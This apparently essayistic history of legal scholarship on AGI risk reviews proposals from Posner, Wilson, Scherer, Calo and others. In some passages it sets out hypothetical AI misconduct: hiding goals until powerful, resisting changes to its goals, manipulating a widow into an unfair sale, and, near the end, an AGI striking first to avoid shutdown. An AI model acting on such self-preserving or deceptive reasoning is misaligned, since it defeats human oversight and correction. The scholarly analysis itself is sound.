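The advice to wait is worse when applied to regulators. LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, introduced an essay on keeping governments' options open by assuming that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build. If an agency needs five years to hire experts and learn how to inspect AI companies, and the danger becomes clear only three years before it arrives, a government that waits for clear evidence will be two years late. The government could instead set up the agency early with the power to collect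 information, and leave decisions about restrictions until more is known. The agency might grow and ask for powers it does not need, as McGinnis would probably have warned, but Congress could limit its budget and require it to seek renewal every few years.

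## Risk review and a treaty: Posner (2004) and Wilson (2013)

McGinnis advised governments to wait until the dangers of AI were better understood. Two other legal writers agreed that those dangers were probably decades away but wanted public institutions to start preparing. Neither wrote mainly about AI. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, discussed superintelligent machines alongside asteroids and engineered plagues in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, published in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* in 2013, proposed a treaty covering AI, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Wilson worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group.

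### Posner on superintelligent machines

Posner sorted catastrophes by cause: nature, scientific accidents, side effects of ordinary human activity, and deliberate attacks. He put AI among the scientific accidents, with particle accelerators and nanotechnology. He wrote that since technology causes these risks, slowing it down may be the right response.

In *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of Posner's book, Stone (2005) reports that Posner compared robots to genetically modified salmon. Modified salmon that escape might outcompete wild ones, and intelligent robots might one day do the same to people. Posner also noted that chess is modelled on war and that a computer had already beaten the world champion. He thought robots several generations later might be able to defeat any country. The chess victory is weak evidence for this, because a chess program is narrow AI.

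MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* quotes some better arguments from Posner. He thought robots with human intelligence might be "decades, not centuries" away, and agreed with Kurzweil that a computer that reached human intelligence would soon surpass it. He also saw that a robot could be destructive without being conscious.

According to MIRI, Posner worried that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species", whereas Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected machines to take resources that people need, whatever the machines' goals. These views differ, but less than they seem to, because Posner also warned that robots might be indiscriminately destructive unless people programmed them carefully, and robots could be destructive in this way without rebelling.

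### Why dedicated measures could wait

Posner then left AI out of his detailed analysis, which concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One* that Posner set aside superintelligent machines and self-copying nanomachines because they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific progress.

According to Stone, Posner reasoned that because the danger from nanomachines was remote, people had time to learn more about it before choosing a response. The same argument applies to AI, but it has the same drawback as McGinnis's advice to wait, since the information may come too late to act on.

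Posner still wanted governments to act in the meantime. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the book, he wrote that the total risk would be greater in several decades than it was then. He took "modest comfort" from this because it left time to prepare, but he added that "we must begin".

### The price of extinction

Posner wanted to compare these dangers using cost-benefit analysis. In its simplest version, protection is worth buying if it costs less each year than the average yearly harm it prevents. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, imagined a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar rule for negligence law in 1947, under which people are careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause.

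In the book, Posner applied this method to an accident that could happen only once. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island were smashing gold nuclei together in a machine called RHIC. A few people feared that a collision might create a "strangelet", a particle that would turn whatever it touched into more strange matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Most experts thought the chance was extremely small. Stone sets out Posner's calculation, which discounts future costs and benefits by 3 per cent a year.

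1. RHIC cost $600 million to build. Running it for ten years at $130 million a year adds $1.1 billion in present value, for a total of $1.7 billion.
2. Posner put the benefits at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the ten years. If there is no risk, RHIC is worth $400 million more than it costs.
3. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $50,000 for each of 12 billion people. About six billion people were alive, and he doubled the number as a rough allowance for future generations.
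4. He assumed that the chance of a disaster was 1 in 10 million each year. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years.

The total cost is now $2.2 billion, which is $100 million more than the benefits. Posner concluded that RHIC should close, at least temporarily.

That conclusion holds only if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 12 million a year, and Posner's figure is barely above it. Parson reports that he chose a number between the estimates of two groups of scientists, one from Brookhaven and one from CERN, the European physics laboratory. He used an early draft of the Brookhaven estimate, which that group later raised tenfold. All the groups' figures were meant as upper limits, and they give very different results when put into Posner's calculation:

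| Chance of disaster each year | Who used it | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven group, main figure | $10 billion | –$9.8 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | $500 million | –$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN group | $10 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven group, other assumptions | $10,000 | +$400 million |

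The benefits are just as uncertain. Parson points out that if they were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, RHIC would not be worth building even if it were perfectly safe.

### Problems with the value of a life

Economists estimate the value of a life from the risks people accept for money. If workers want an extra $7,000 to face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, they value a life at $7 million. Posner cited that figure as the average estimate, but he valued a life at only $50,000 for the smallest risks, arguing that people accept tiny risks for almost nothing. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for this reduction "remotely persuasive".

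The reduction also has the strange result that killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing all of it. Posner used $2 million a life for an asteroid strike that has a 1 in 250,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1.5 billion people, which makes the loss $3 quadrillion. If he had used $2 million in both cases, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion. RHIC would then only about break even, even at the CERN group's reassuring figure of 1 in 500 million.

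Future generations make the calculation even harder. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. But if everyone who might ever live counts equally, people alive today would have to give up almost everything to protect future generations. Posner admitted he did not know how much people should care about their remote descendants.

When Posner didn't know the probability of a disaster, he sometimes worked backwards from government spending to the probability that would justify it. NASA spent $3.9 million a year on cataloguing nearby asteroids and similar objects. Dividing this by the $3 quadrillion loss from a strike gives a probability of about 1 in 770 million. The estimated probability of a strike was about 3,000 times higher, so Posner argued for spending more. Parson agreed in this case, since astronomers can count asteroids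 and study old craters, but noted that the method does not show whether extra spending would reduce the risk, which matters because money spent on stopping an asteroid is wasted if nothing can stop it.

### Applying the method to AI

Researchers can use old craters to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, but they have no similar record for superintelligent machines. Suppose an AI project would bring benefits worth $10 billion. If extinction costs $600 trillion, the project is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 60,000 chance of extinction. One expert might put the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a billion, and the calculation cannot show which is right. The philosopher Don Howard made a similar complaint about risk analysis of experiments on dangerous viruses, summing it up in *Apocalyptomania* as "garbage in, garbage out".

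The calculation is still useful because it shows how confident the project's supporters need to be. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at, say, 1 in 1,000 should oppose the project, since the expected loss is $600 billion. Supporters need good evidence that the chance is below 1 in 60,000, rather than a general feeling that the machine will probably be safe.

The benefits of AI raise questions of value as well as fact. In a passage reproduced on Pablo Stafforini's page *Richard Posner*, Posner considered the hope that technology would turn people into nearly immortal "near-gods". He thought this was a doubtful benefit, and perhaps itself a form of extinction. Someone who wants to live for a thousand years would value it much more highly.

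Posner had another method for cases where the numbers were too uncertain, the "tolerable windows" approach, in which a government rules out spending that is clearly too low or clearly too high and chooses something in between. He used it to argue for postponing a planned upgrade of RHIC while physicists did more research. That makes sense for a collider, which will be just as useful a few years later, but an AI project is harder to postpone if a competitor might finish first.

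### Who should judge the risk

Posner wanted neutral experts, not the scientists involved, to judge whether an experiment was safe. Brookhaven had chosen the four physicists who first assessed RHIC, and all of them arguably had something to gain from its success. According to a hostile review published by the Mises Institute, he proposed that a federal agency assess the costs and benefits of each risky scientific project, and that an "international EPA", named after the US Environmental Protection Agency, deal with global warming. The reviewer, who called the state the greatest catastrophe, objected that all of Posner's solutions relied on it.

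Neutral experts may be hard to find. The people who understand a new accelerator best are often those who want to use it, and many leading AI researchers work for companies that sell AI. An agency could hire some of them and forbid them to own shares in those companies, but it would have to pay well. Stone warned that officials might ignore the analysis. He cited a 1967 article which found that the people in charge of water supplies had completely disregarded economists' advice.

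Posner also complained that the law was doing little to control catastrophic risks, and that his fellow lawyers might even be increasing them by exaggerating how much counterterrorism measures would harm civil liberties. The publisher's summary at the bookseller Powell's lists a "scientifically literate legal profession" among his remedies. Parson agreed that lawyers and scientists should weigh liberty against security, but found Posner one-sided because advocates of security had not shown that they could be trusted to respect liberty. An agency that could inspect any computer for dangerous AI would raise the same problem.

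Other reactions to the book were mixed. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in the *New York Times* that people ignore its message "at (a small risk of) our (very great) peril". Parson accepted that the dangers deserved more attention, but called Posner's common framework "so rough as to be nearly useless".

### Courts and the end of the world

The lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's much more powerful accelerator, make Posner's complaint about lawyers look stronger. Wilson used these cases to argue that courts are badly equipped to handle unlikely catastrophes. An American appeals court rejected one lawsuit because the plaintiffs had shown only "potential adverse consequences" and not a credible threat. Germany's Constitutional Court considered the theories of catastrophe unsubstantiated, and the European Court of Human Rights gave no reasons for refusing to stop the collider.

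A court that considers only the probability of harm will treat a threat to a barn like an equally likely threat to the planet. A 1 in a million chance of losing a $100,000 barn has an expected cost of ten cents, while the same chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $600 million, even at Posner's low valuation. But if judges had to hear every claim that an experiment might end the world, anyone could delay research by inventing a theory. Wilson cites estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 million, and an ordinary judge would have trouble choosing between them.

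American rules of evidence add another difficulty. Before letting an expert testify, federal judges usually consider whether other scientists can test the expert's theory and whether they generally accept it. Nobody can test a theory of human extinction by letting it happen, but scientists can test parts of the theory, such as whether an AI in a laboratory tries to stop people from changing its goals. A sensible court would admit evidence from these partial tests.

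### Wilson's account of AI risk

Wilson was concerned with global catastrophes and "existential" risks. He thought global catastrophes would include an event that killed ten million people but not one that killed ten thousand. Existential risks threaten extinction or permanent harm to humanity's future. He thought bioengineering already posed such a risk, while AI was "nowhere near" that level but might reach it within a few decades.

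His account of the danger relied heavily on the Singularity Institute. Even if most developers tried to build friendly AI, some people or companies might not. An AI might fail mechanically, or a computer virus might disrupt one that managed nuclear weapons. Its programmers might give it a harmful goal by mistake, or a well-meant one that conflicted with people's interests. It might compete with humans for scarce resources. Finally, people might choose to abandon their bodies and transfer themselves to machines.

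These dangers call for different laws. Better testing might prevent a mechanical failure, and a government could forbid anyone to connect an AI to nuclear weapons. Neither measure would do much about an AI that hides its goals until it is powerful. Wilson concluded that AI posed a "clear" catastrophic or existential risk, but he did not estimate how likely any of these events was. He thought even a tiny chance deserved attention, so his argument did not depend on an exact figure. However, anyone applying his treaty would need a way to decide which projects to restrict first.

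### The gaps in existing treaties

According to Wilson, international law left AI and nanotechnology essentially unregulated. He therefore examined the treaties on bioengineering, where countries had made some rules. His main test case was a dangerous laboratory-made virus, such as the bird flu that scientists engineered in 2011 to spread easily among ferrets.

- **The Convention on Biological Diversity** requires countries to control the risks from modified organisms. It does not specify how, and has no way to enforce the duty.
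- **The Cartagena Protocol**, which adds to that convention, deals mainly with organisms that cross borders. If a virus escapes from a laboratory and may spread abroad, the country has to warn its neighbours, by which time the disaster may have started. Each government also decides for itself which risks are acceptable.
- **The Biological Weapons Convention** bans germ weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes, which is how most dangerous viruses would be made. It has no inspectors.
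- **A Council of Europe convention** forbids changes to the human genome that children would inherit, but binds only the European countries that have joined.

The United States had not joined the first two, and in 2001 it withdrew from talks on adding inspections to the third. None of these treaties would cover an AI, which is not an organism. But the same gaps would matter in a treaty on AI, because a company that builds a dangerous AI will probably have a peaceful purpose, such as curing diseases, and may do all the work in one country.

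### How the treaty would work

Wilson wanted one treaty to cover all three technologies, and he wanted its members to be able to extend it to other technologies. He thought every country should join, because researchers could otherwise move somewhere with weaker rules. One physicist had threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

For example, if a company in a member country planned to build an AI that could rewrite its own code, the treaty would require it to register its laboratory, announce the project, let international inspectors see its records, and protect its building and computers against thieves. The company's government would have to keep the number of such laboratories low enough to supervise, and might have to pay for serious damage if it supervised them badly.

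A permanent body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public then examines the project. If it finds "reasonable grounds for concern", the company has to address them before it can continue. The body can also require permits, restrict the design or ban the technology. Wilson's proposal is a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it. It would oblige countries to act, while under the weaker form in the 1992 climate treaty, they should only avoid using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

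If nobody can estimate the risk, the experts plan for the worst case and order precautions with a modest cost. Wilson's example is a failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. But nobody knew how to build a reliable failsafe for a machine cleverer than its designers. A switch that works only when the AI allows people to use it would satisfy an inspector but wouldn't protect anyone, and finding out how to build a reliable one might be very expensive.

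Under Wilson's proposed treaty, the public could comment before the experts made a major decision, and independent organisations could observe meetings. Citizens who still thought the project too dangerous could go to court. Wilson suggested either national "science courts" or an international court open to individuals, with judges who understand science and must consider minority opinions. For some projects, the company would have to prove that the risk was acceptable. Since nobody could define a finished friendly AI, this rule might amount to a ban on its project.

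The company's researchers would have to take safety training and follow a code of conduct. Wilson compared this to the bar associations that discipline American lawyers, who must report colleagues for serious misconduct. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers need a licence to practise, while anyone with a computer can write a program. The treaty would also let experts remove dangerous details from the researchers' papers before publication.

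Governments could override the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. A similar vote could change the treaty and bind the countries that opposed it. Wilson took this idea from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which two-thirds of the members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. Using the same procedure to add a whole technology would be much more ambitious. The United States had rejected inspections of its biological laboratories, so it would be unlikely to let other countries vote to restrict its AI companies.

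### Verifying the treaty

McGinnis had objected in 2010 that nobody could check whether countries were secretly continuing AI research, and Wilson did not have a good answer. He knew how difficult inspections could be, since he mentioned the dispute over whether Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful and noted in a footnote that American officials thought countries could easily disguise work on germ weapons as legitimate research. Work on AI would be even easier to disguise.

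Registration works for companies that are willing to register. Wilson modeled the idea on an American law that requires food factories to register with the Food and Drug Administration. A factory has to ship its food to make money, so inspectors can trace the food back to it. A secret AI project can run for years without shipping anything, which leaves inspectors with no product to trace.

He had a better proposal for biology, borrowed from the Harvard biologist George Church. Governments would license the machines that make DNA, fit them with electronic locators and program them to refuse dangerous sequences. In 2013 the equivalent for AI would have meant tracking more than a billion ordinary computers. By 2026 governments could track the specialised chips in large data centres instead. But a chip cannot screen its work the way a DNA machine can screen orders against a list of known viruses,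 because there is no such list of dangerous AIs.

The duty to report colleagues might help more than Wilson suggested. A large secret project needs many researchers, and any of them could tell the inspectors. This would work best in countries that protect whistleblowers. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, and the outside world learned its full extent only after scientists defected years later.

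Seth Baum, a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, admired Wilson's article and said in *Meet The Team Tuesdays* that it reminded him of the better parts of Posner's book. Wilson and Baum (2013) then considered who should run the treaty in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*. They looked at the United Nations Environment Programme but thought AI seemed to fall outside its mandate. They suggested that a new international body might be best, starting with study and discussion of the technologies. Few others took up the legal question. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* still counted only a handful of studies of whether international law or the UN is fit to deal with global catastrophic risks.

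### Which of these institutions existed in 2026

By 2026 governments had created several bodies to study AI, but few with the powers that Posner or Wilson wanted.

| Proposal | Closest equivalent for AI in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| National review of risky projects (Posner) | The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AIs | It cannot stop a project |
| International body of experts (Wilson) | A United Nations scientific panel on AI, created in 2025 | It reports on the evidence but cannot make rules |
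| Binding worldwide treaty (Wilson) | The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024 | It is mainly about human rights and democracy, and leaves out national defence |
| Registration of dangerous research (Wilson) | The European Union's duty to report the largest general-purpose AIs | It does not cover military projects or the rest of the world |
| Science courts (Wilson) | None | Ordinary courts hear cases about AI |
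| Professional discipline for researchers (Wilson) | None, though California protects some employees who report serious dangers | Researchers need no licence and have no general duty to report colleagues |
| International review of publications (Wilson) | None | Companies and researchers mostly decide for themselves |

The European duty to report is the closest to what Wilson had in mind. He left it to experts to decide which research was dangerous enough to register, whereas the European rule requires a company to notify the European Commission if it uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose AI. Officials can check that figure against the company's chips and electricity bills without understanding the AI's goals. But the threshold measures a project's size, not its danger, so a company that trains an equally powerful AI more efficiently may not have to report it under this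 rule.

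## Why legal scholars and AGI-risk writers rarely engaged

Wilson based much of his account of AI risk on the Singularity Institute's work, and McGinnis had used the Institute's writing in 2010, but few other lawyers drew on it. The early lawyers who wrote about robots mostly left AGI aside, and the Institute's writers made little use of law reviews. When Yudkowsky discussed rules for AI in 2001, his examples came from Isaac Asimov's stories and the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology.

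### Who cited whom

These are some of the main links between the two groups:

| Work | Writing it cites on AGI or its dangers | Legal material it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Solum, 1992 | Forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil | Stone's 1972 article, with its footnote on computers |
| McGinnis, 2010 | Joy, Kurzweil and *Creating Friendly AI* | One earlier article on AI, from 1992 |
| Calo on open robots, 2011 | McGinnis | Lehman-Wilzig, Solum and McGinnis, in one footnote |
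| Wilson, 2013 | The Singularity Institute, at length | Treaties, and lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Most of the field | About ten works, including Solum, Posner, Hallevy, McGinnis and Wilson |
| Scherer, 2016 | Warnings by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak | Calo, Hallevy and Hubbard, among others |

Legal scholars also overlooked each other's work. McGinnis's ninth footnote, on how little lawyers had written about AI, omits Lehman-Wilzig's 1981 article, and Solum also omits it. If lawyers missed work on their own subject, their silence about the Singularity Institute is poor evidence that they had read and rejected its arguments. In 2016 Scherer still described "radio silence" from legal scholars on how to regulate AI.

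### Legal work in the 2013 survey

Among AGI-risk writers, Sotala and Yampolskiy made the fullest attempt to use legal scholarship. The journal version of their survey has 314 numbered references, of which about ten, or about 3 per cent, deal with how law should treat or control AI. Lawyers wrote roughly half of those. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not cite Hubbard, Calo, Chopra and White, or Richards and Smart.

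Some of these omissions follow from the survey's scope. Sotala and Yampolskiy left out most work on machine ethics and most of the debate about military robots. They did not say that they were excluding legal work, but the same reasoning would justify leaving out an article about kitchen robots, though not Hubbard or Chopra and White, who considered machines with the abilities of a person.

The survey covers the legal status of AGIs in one sentence, which lists seven works, including Solum's, Lehman-Wilzig's and Hallevy's, without describing their arguments. The discussion of "legal and economic controls" that follows relies on economists, roboticists and futurists. For example, Moravec wanted governments to tax robots to support people and to legally require AGIs to be safe and obedient.

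A contract lawyer could have partly answered one of the survey's objections to these controls. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that AGIs could ruin people while respecting their property rights, by selling them addictive products or talking them into one bad trade after another. Suppose an AI that manages a widow's affairs persuades her to sell it her $400,000 house for $250,000. Even if she signs willingly, a court may cancel the sale for "undue influence", meaning that the buyer exploited her trust. Courts can also refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. The law therefore offers more protection than the survey suggests, though the objection is still a good one against an AI clever enough to make every trade look fair or powerful enough to ignore the court.

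Another footnote in the survey gives the economist James Miller's point that judges cannot always apply laws literally, because legislators do not foresee every situation, and that a definition of friendliness would have the same defect. Legal philosophers had argued about this problem for decades. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against taking vehicles into a park covers bicycles and roller skates. A judge can consider what the rule is for, and people who wanted an AI to follow human values needed it to do something similar. The survey did not draw on the legal debate here.

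### Review boards for AGI research

Sotala and Yampolskiy used lawyers' work more when they discussed regulation. They said Wilson's proposed treaty was possibly the most detailed plan for regulating AGI so far. They also described Posner's plan for a federal board that would review dangerous research and forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival.

They also include a proposal from *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, for boards to review AGI research. These would be similar to the institutional review boards at American universities, which decide whether researchers may carry out experiments on people. A board could supervise a project, limit its funding, or ban some or all of it, while encouraging research on safety.

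The survey does not discuss how much the two kinds of board differ in power. Posner's board would have had legal authority to stop a private company. University boards get much of their power from public money, because the government requires them for the experiments on people that it funds. A company that paid for its own AI research could ignore such a board unless legislators gave the board more authority.

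Lawyers had also criticized the university boards. The law professor Philip Hamburger argued in 2004 that making researchers get permission before they question people amounts to licensing speech, which the US Constitution generally forbids. An AI company might make the same argument against a board that stopped it from writing or publishing code.

A board would also have to know which research to stop. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed speeding up safety research relative to research that makes AI more capable, but admitted that people often can't tell which kind of progress reduces the risk. For example, better computer networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to take over, or they might be harder to attack. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between AGI and narrow AI.

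The survey lists further obstacles. Researchers who think the rules are silly may follow the letter but not the intent, companies will lobby, and a single country that refuses to cooperate could cause a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy were still "generally supportive of regulation" because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes. They saw funding safety research as the primary solution, which is close to the view of McGinnis, who opposed regulation.

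### Distant machines and present disputes

The two groups wrote about technology on different timescales. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote about machines that many researchers expected in 20 to 100 years. Calo wrote in 2011 about robots that people could already buy, and a lawyer advising a robot company had little use for a theory of superintelligence.

But Solum and Hubbard wrote about machines that were just as distant, and environmental lawyers write about the climate of 2100. Sotala and Yampolskiy compared AGI with asteroids. If an asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation strikes once every 100,000 years, the chance of a strike in the next century is about 0.1 per cent. People still think prevention is worth studying, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI within a century was considerably more likely than such a strike.

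Both groups also worried about some of the same existing machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey discusses APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice, and cites a 1992 warning that doctors might come to follow it automatically, until it in effect made the decisions. Millar and Kerr made a very similar argument about IBM's Watson at the We Robot conference in 2012. A third of the papers at that conference were about military robots, and the survey also covers weapons that give a human operator only seconds to overrule the computer. The survey cites none of those papers, and different dates cannot explain the omission.

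A related explanation is that lawyers reason from real disputes, and there had not yet been any lawsuits over AGI. Solum got around this by inventing lawsuits, as law teachers often do. Legislators can also prepare for a disaster that has never happened. In 1957, before the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant in the US had started up, Congress limited what nuclear power companies would owe after a major accident. The companies had asked for protection because insurers would not cover the whole risk. Before 2014 no industry was pressing Congress for a law on AGI, so lawyers had no bill to criticise or clients to advise.

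### Science fiction

Lawyers who wanted people to take robot law seriously had a reason to avoid the subject of killer robots. Richards and Smart, like Solum before them, mentioned the *Terminator* films only to set them aside.

Yet the same scholars were comfortable with other science fiction. Hubbard's *Do Androids Dream?* borrows from the title of a Philip K. Dick novel, and Hallevy's *I, Robot – I, Criminal* from Asimov. They accepted stories in which a robot demands its freedom or kills someone because a court could hear either case, whereas human extinction would leave no court to hear one.

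Some respected people also thought the subject was a waste of time. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that Daniel Dennett, whose philosophy Chopra and White relied on, had called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts people from more immediate threats. Others compared the belief that AGI would arrive this century to religious faith. Such views may well have discouraged law professors from writing about AGI.

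### Doubts about regulation

Scherer thought the silence unsurprising because licensing, research oversight and tort law seemed badly suited to AI. This can explain only a small part of it, since legal scholars often write about laws that are hard to enforce, such as those against tax evasion and online piracy. McGinnis drew on his doubts about enforcement for much of his essay.

Such doubts probably mattered more among AGI-risk writers. Yudkowsky preferred strategies that one small group could carry out, and anyone who expects a small team to finish before Congress acts has little reason to study legislation. Goertzel and Pitt thought that politicians might do nothing until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement as startling as the first Soviet satellite. By then, full AGI might arrive before countries could negotiate a treaty.

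Other AGI-risk writers gave reasons to think the law might work after all. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, observed that computer progress depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which a government could regulate and nobody could build in secret. Carl Shulman suggested that AIs could serve as arms inspectors. A human inspector may learn a military laboratory's secrets, but an AI inspector might have full access and be able to report only treaty violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves doubted that AGI would be as easy to hide as McGinnis and Miller believed, because the most advanced research tends to need large investments.

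These ideas needed people who knew about trade controls and weapons inspections. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, years after Branwen made his point.

### Journals and careers

Career incentives probably explain more of the gap than doubts do. American law professors make their reputations with articles in law reviews, most of which are edited by law students, so a young professor would have gained little from commenting on a Singularity Institute report. Computer scientists would likewise have gained little from publishing in a law review. MIRI recommended the 2013 survey as an introduction for "the uninitiated", but few lawyers would have come across it. An event organised by the mathematician Olle Häggström led to its publication in a physics journal.

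Legal scholars and AGI-risk writers could easily have read each other's work if they had known what to look for. The survey's reference list includes web addresses for Solum's, Hallevy's and McGinnis's articles, and the Institute put its own reports online.

Several of the exceptions involved people who knew each other:

- **Grant Wilson** worked and wrote with Seth Baum at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.
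- **J. Storrs Hall** and Peter Asaro, who shared a session at the first We Robot conference, both appear in Sotala and Yampolskiy's references.
- **Matthew Scherer** thanked Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, and Daniel Dewey, another AGI-risk researcher, for comments on his drafts. Sotala and Yampolskiy had thanked the same two people.

An acknowledgment doesn't show how much someone's advice mattered, and McGinnis seems to have found the Institute's work without any such connection. But the pattern fits the idea that legal scholars and AGI-risk writers rarely engaged mostly because they seldom met.

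### Scherer's certification plan

By 2016, a lawyer writing about AI risk could cite well-known figures instead of an unfamiliar institute. Scherer began with Elon Musk, who had said in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that some national or international oversight might be wise. Scherer found it striking that technology industry leaders were voicing these fears themselves.

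He did not think AI was impossible to regulate, partly because large companies were doing a growing share of AI development. He proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act that would give each institution the work it was best suited to do. Legislators would set the general aims because they are elected. A new agency would hire experts, write the detailed rules and certify AIs, and courts would decide who pays after an accident. The makers and operators of a certified AI would have limited liability, while those of an uncertified one would be strictly liable for the harm it caused.

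This gives companies a reason to seek certification, but that reason is weakest for a small company with a dangerous product. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and making it safe enough to certify costs $1 million a year. The average damage is $2 million a year, so a company that could pay the full $2 billion should make the AI safe. A company worth $100 million can lose only that much, so its average loss is $100,000 a year and it saves money by skipping certification. Scherer's plan would therefore need compulsory insurance, or a ban on the riskiest uncertified AIs, to deal with the catastrophes he mentioned.

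### Calo's doubts about an AI apocalypse

Calo had set the larger questions aside in 2011, but he addressed them in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), which devoted a section to what he called the "AI apocalypse". He mainly criticized Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which had become the usual citation for the danger. Calo accepted that any risk to humanity deserves some thought, but he saw no existential threat in the foreseeable future and feared that too much attention to one would distract policymakers from harm that AI was already causing.

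Calo reported that critics within AI research saw no path to a machine with general intelligence, and that existing techniques could not reproduce even the mind of a lower mammal. This argument looks weaker now, since by 2026 a single AI could write software, translate novels and discuss a legal case. Calo also noted that most of the people giving the warnings did not work in AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an exception. But expertise may be less useful here than it sounds. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited research suggesting that AI experts are bad at predicting AGI because they rarely find out in time whether their forecasts were right, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions from either side.

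He also argued that an AI would not wish to dominate unless somebody programmed it to. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, who joked that computers do not have testosterone. The AGI-risk writers' argument never depended on such a wish, because power is useful for almost any goal.

Calo's most interesting objection was to Bostrom's example of an AI that destroys the Earth while trying to make paperclips. Calo argued that the machine would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity, a combination he thought about as unlikely as a malicious AI. Bostrom, however, had argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Calo's objection is stronger if he means that competent engineers would not choose such a crude goal, though they could still produce one by accident.

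Calo also joked about Bostrom's claim that we may be living in a computer simulation run by our descendants. If AI kills everyone, Calo wrote, there will be no descendants to run it, so Bostrom must be wrong about something. But Bostrom's two positions are compatible, because he argued that at least one of three things is true, and one of them is that civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations.

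The dispute about attention matters more for policy, but the groups were closer on it than Calo's tone suggests. Calo wanted governments to hire people who understand AI. He also reported calls to remove legal barriers, such as trade secrecy and computer crime laws, that discourage outsiders from testing companies' AIs. He was thinking of biased risk scores in criminal courts, but someone looking for signs of a dangerous AGI would want the same experts and access.

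They disagreed more clearly about whether law keeps up with technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy treated it as well known that legislation lags behind, a common view that Calo called misguided. Some statutes do go out of date, such as a 1986 American law on electronic privacy that fits the internet poorly. But the Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on "unfair and deceptive" practices that applies to new products as easily as old ones. Calo thought the real problem was a lack of expertise. AGI-risk writers who expected a fast takeoff could have learned from the commission's example that a broad standard adopted early may be more useful than a detailed law adopted late.

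### Legal proposals for AGI since 2024

A few years later, some lawyers were working on AGI directly, and one centre for this work was the Institute for Law & AI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project. In 2024 the institute posted *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, a commentary in which Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued that giving AGIs some legal rights would make people safer.

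They began with an AGI whose goals conflict with those of humans. People will want to switch it off, because it uses up resources without giving them anything they value. The AGI can predict this, so it has a reason to strike first, which gives people more reason to switch it off quickly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Some invented scores show how it works:

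| | AGI stays peaceful | AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3 for each | Humans 0, AGI 5 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5, AGI 0 | 1 for each |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side doesn't attack, attacking scores 5 instead of 3, and if it does, attacking scores 1 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if neither had attacked.

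Salib and Goldstein argued that ordinary legal duties would not help, because an AGI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to fear from punishment. A right not to be switched off would not help much either, since the AGI could not trust people to respect it. Humans and the AGI could not simply sign a peace treaty, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue.

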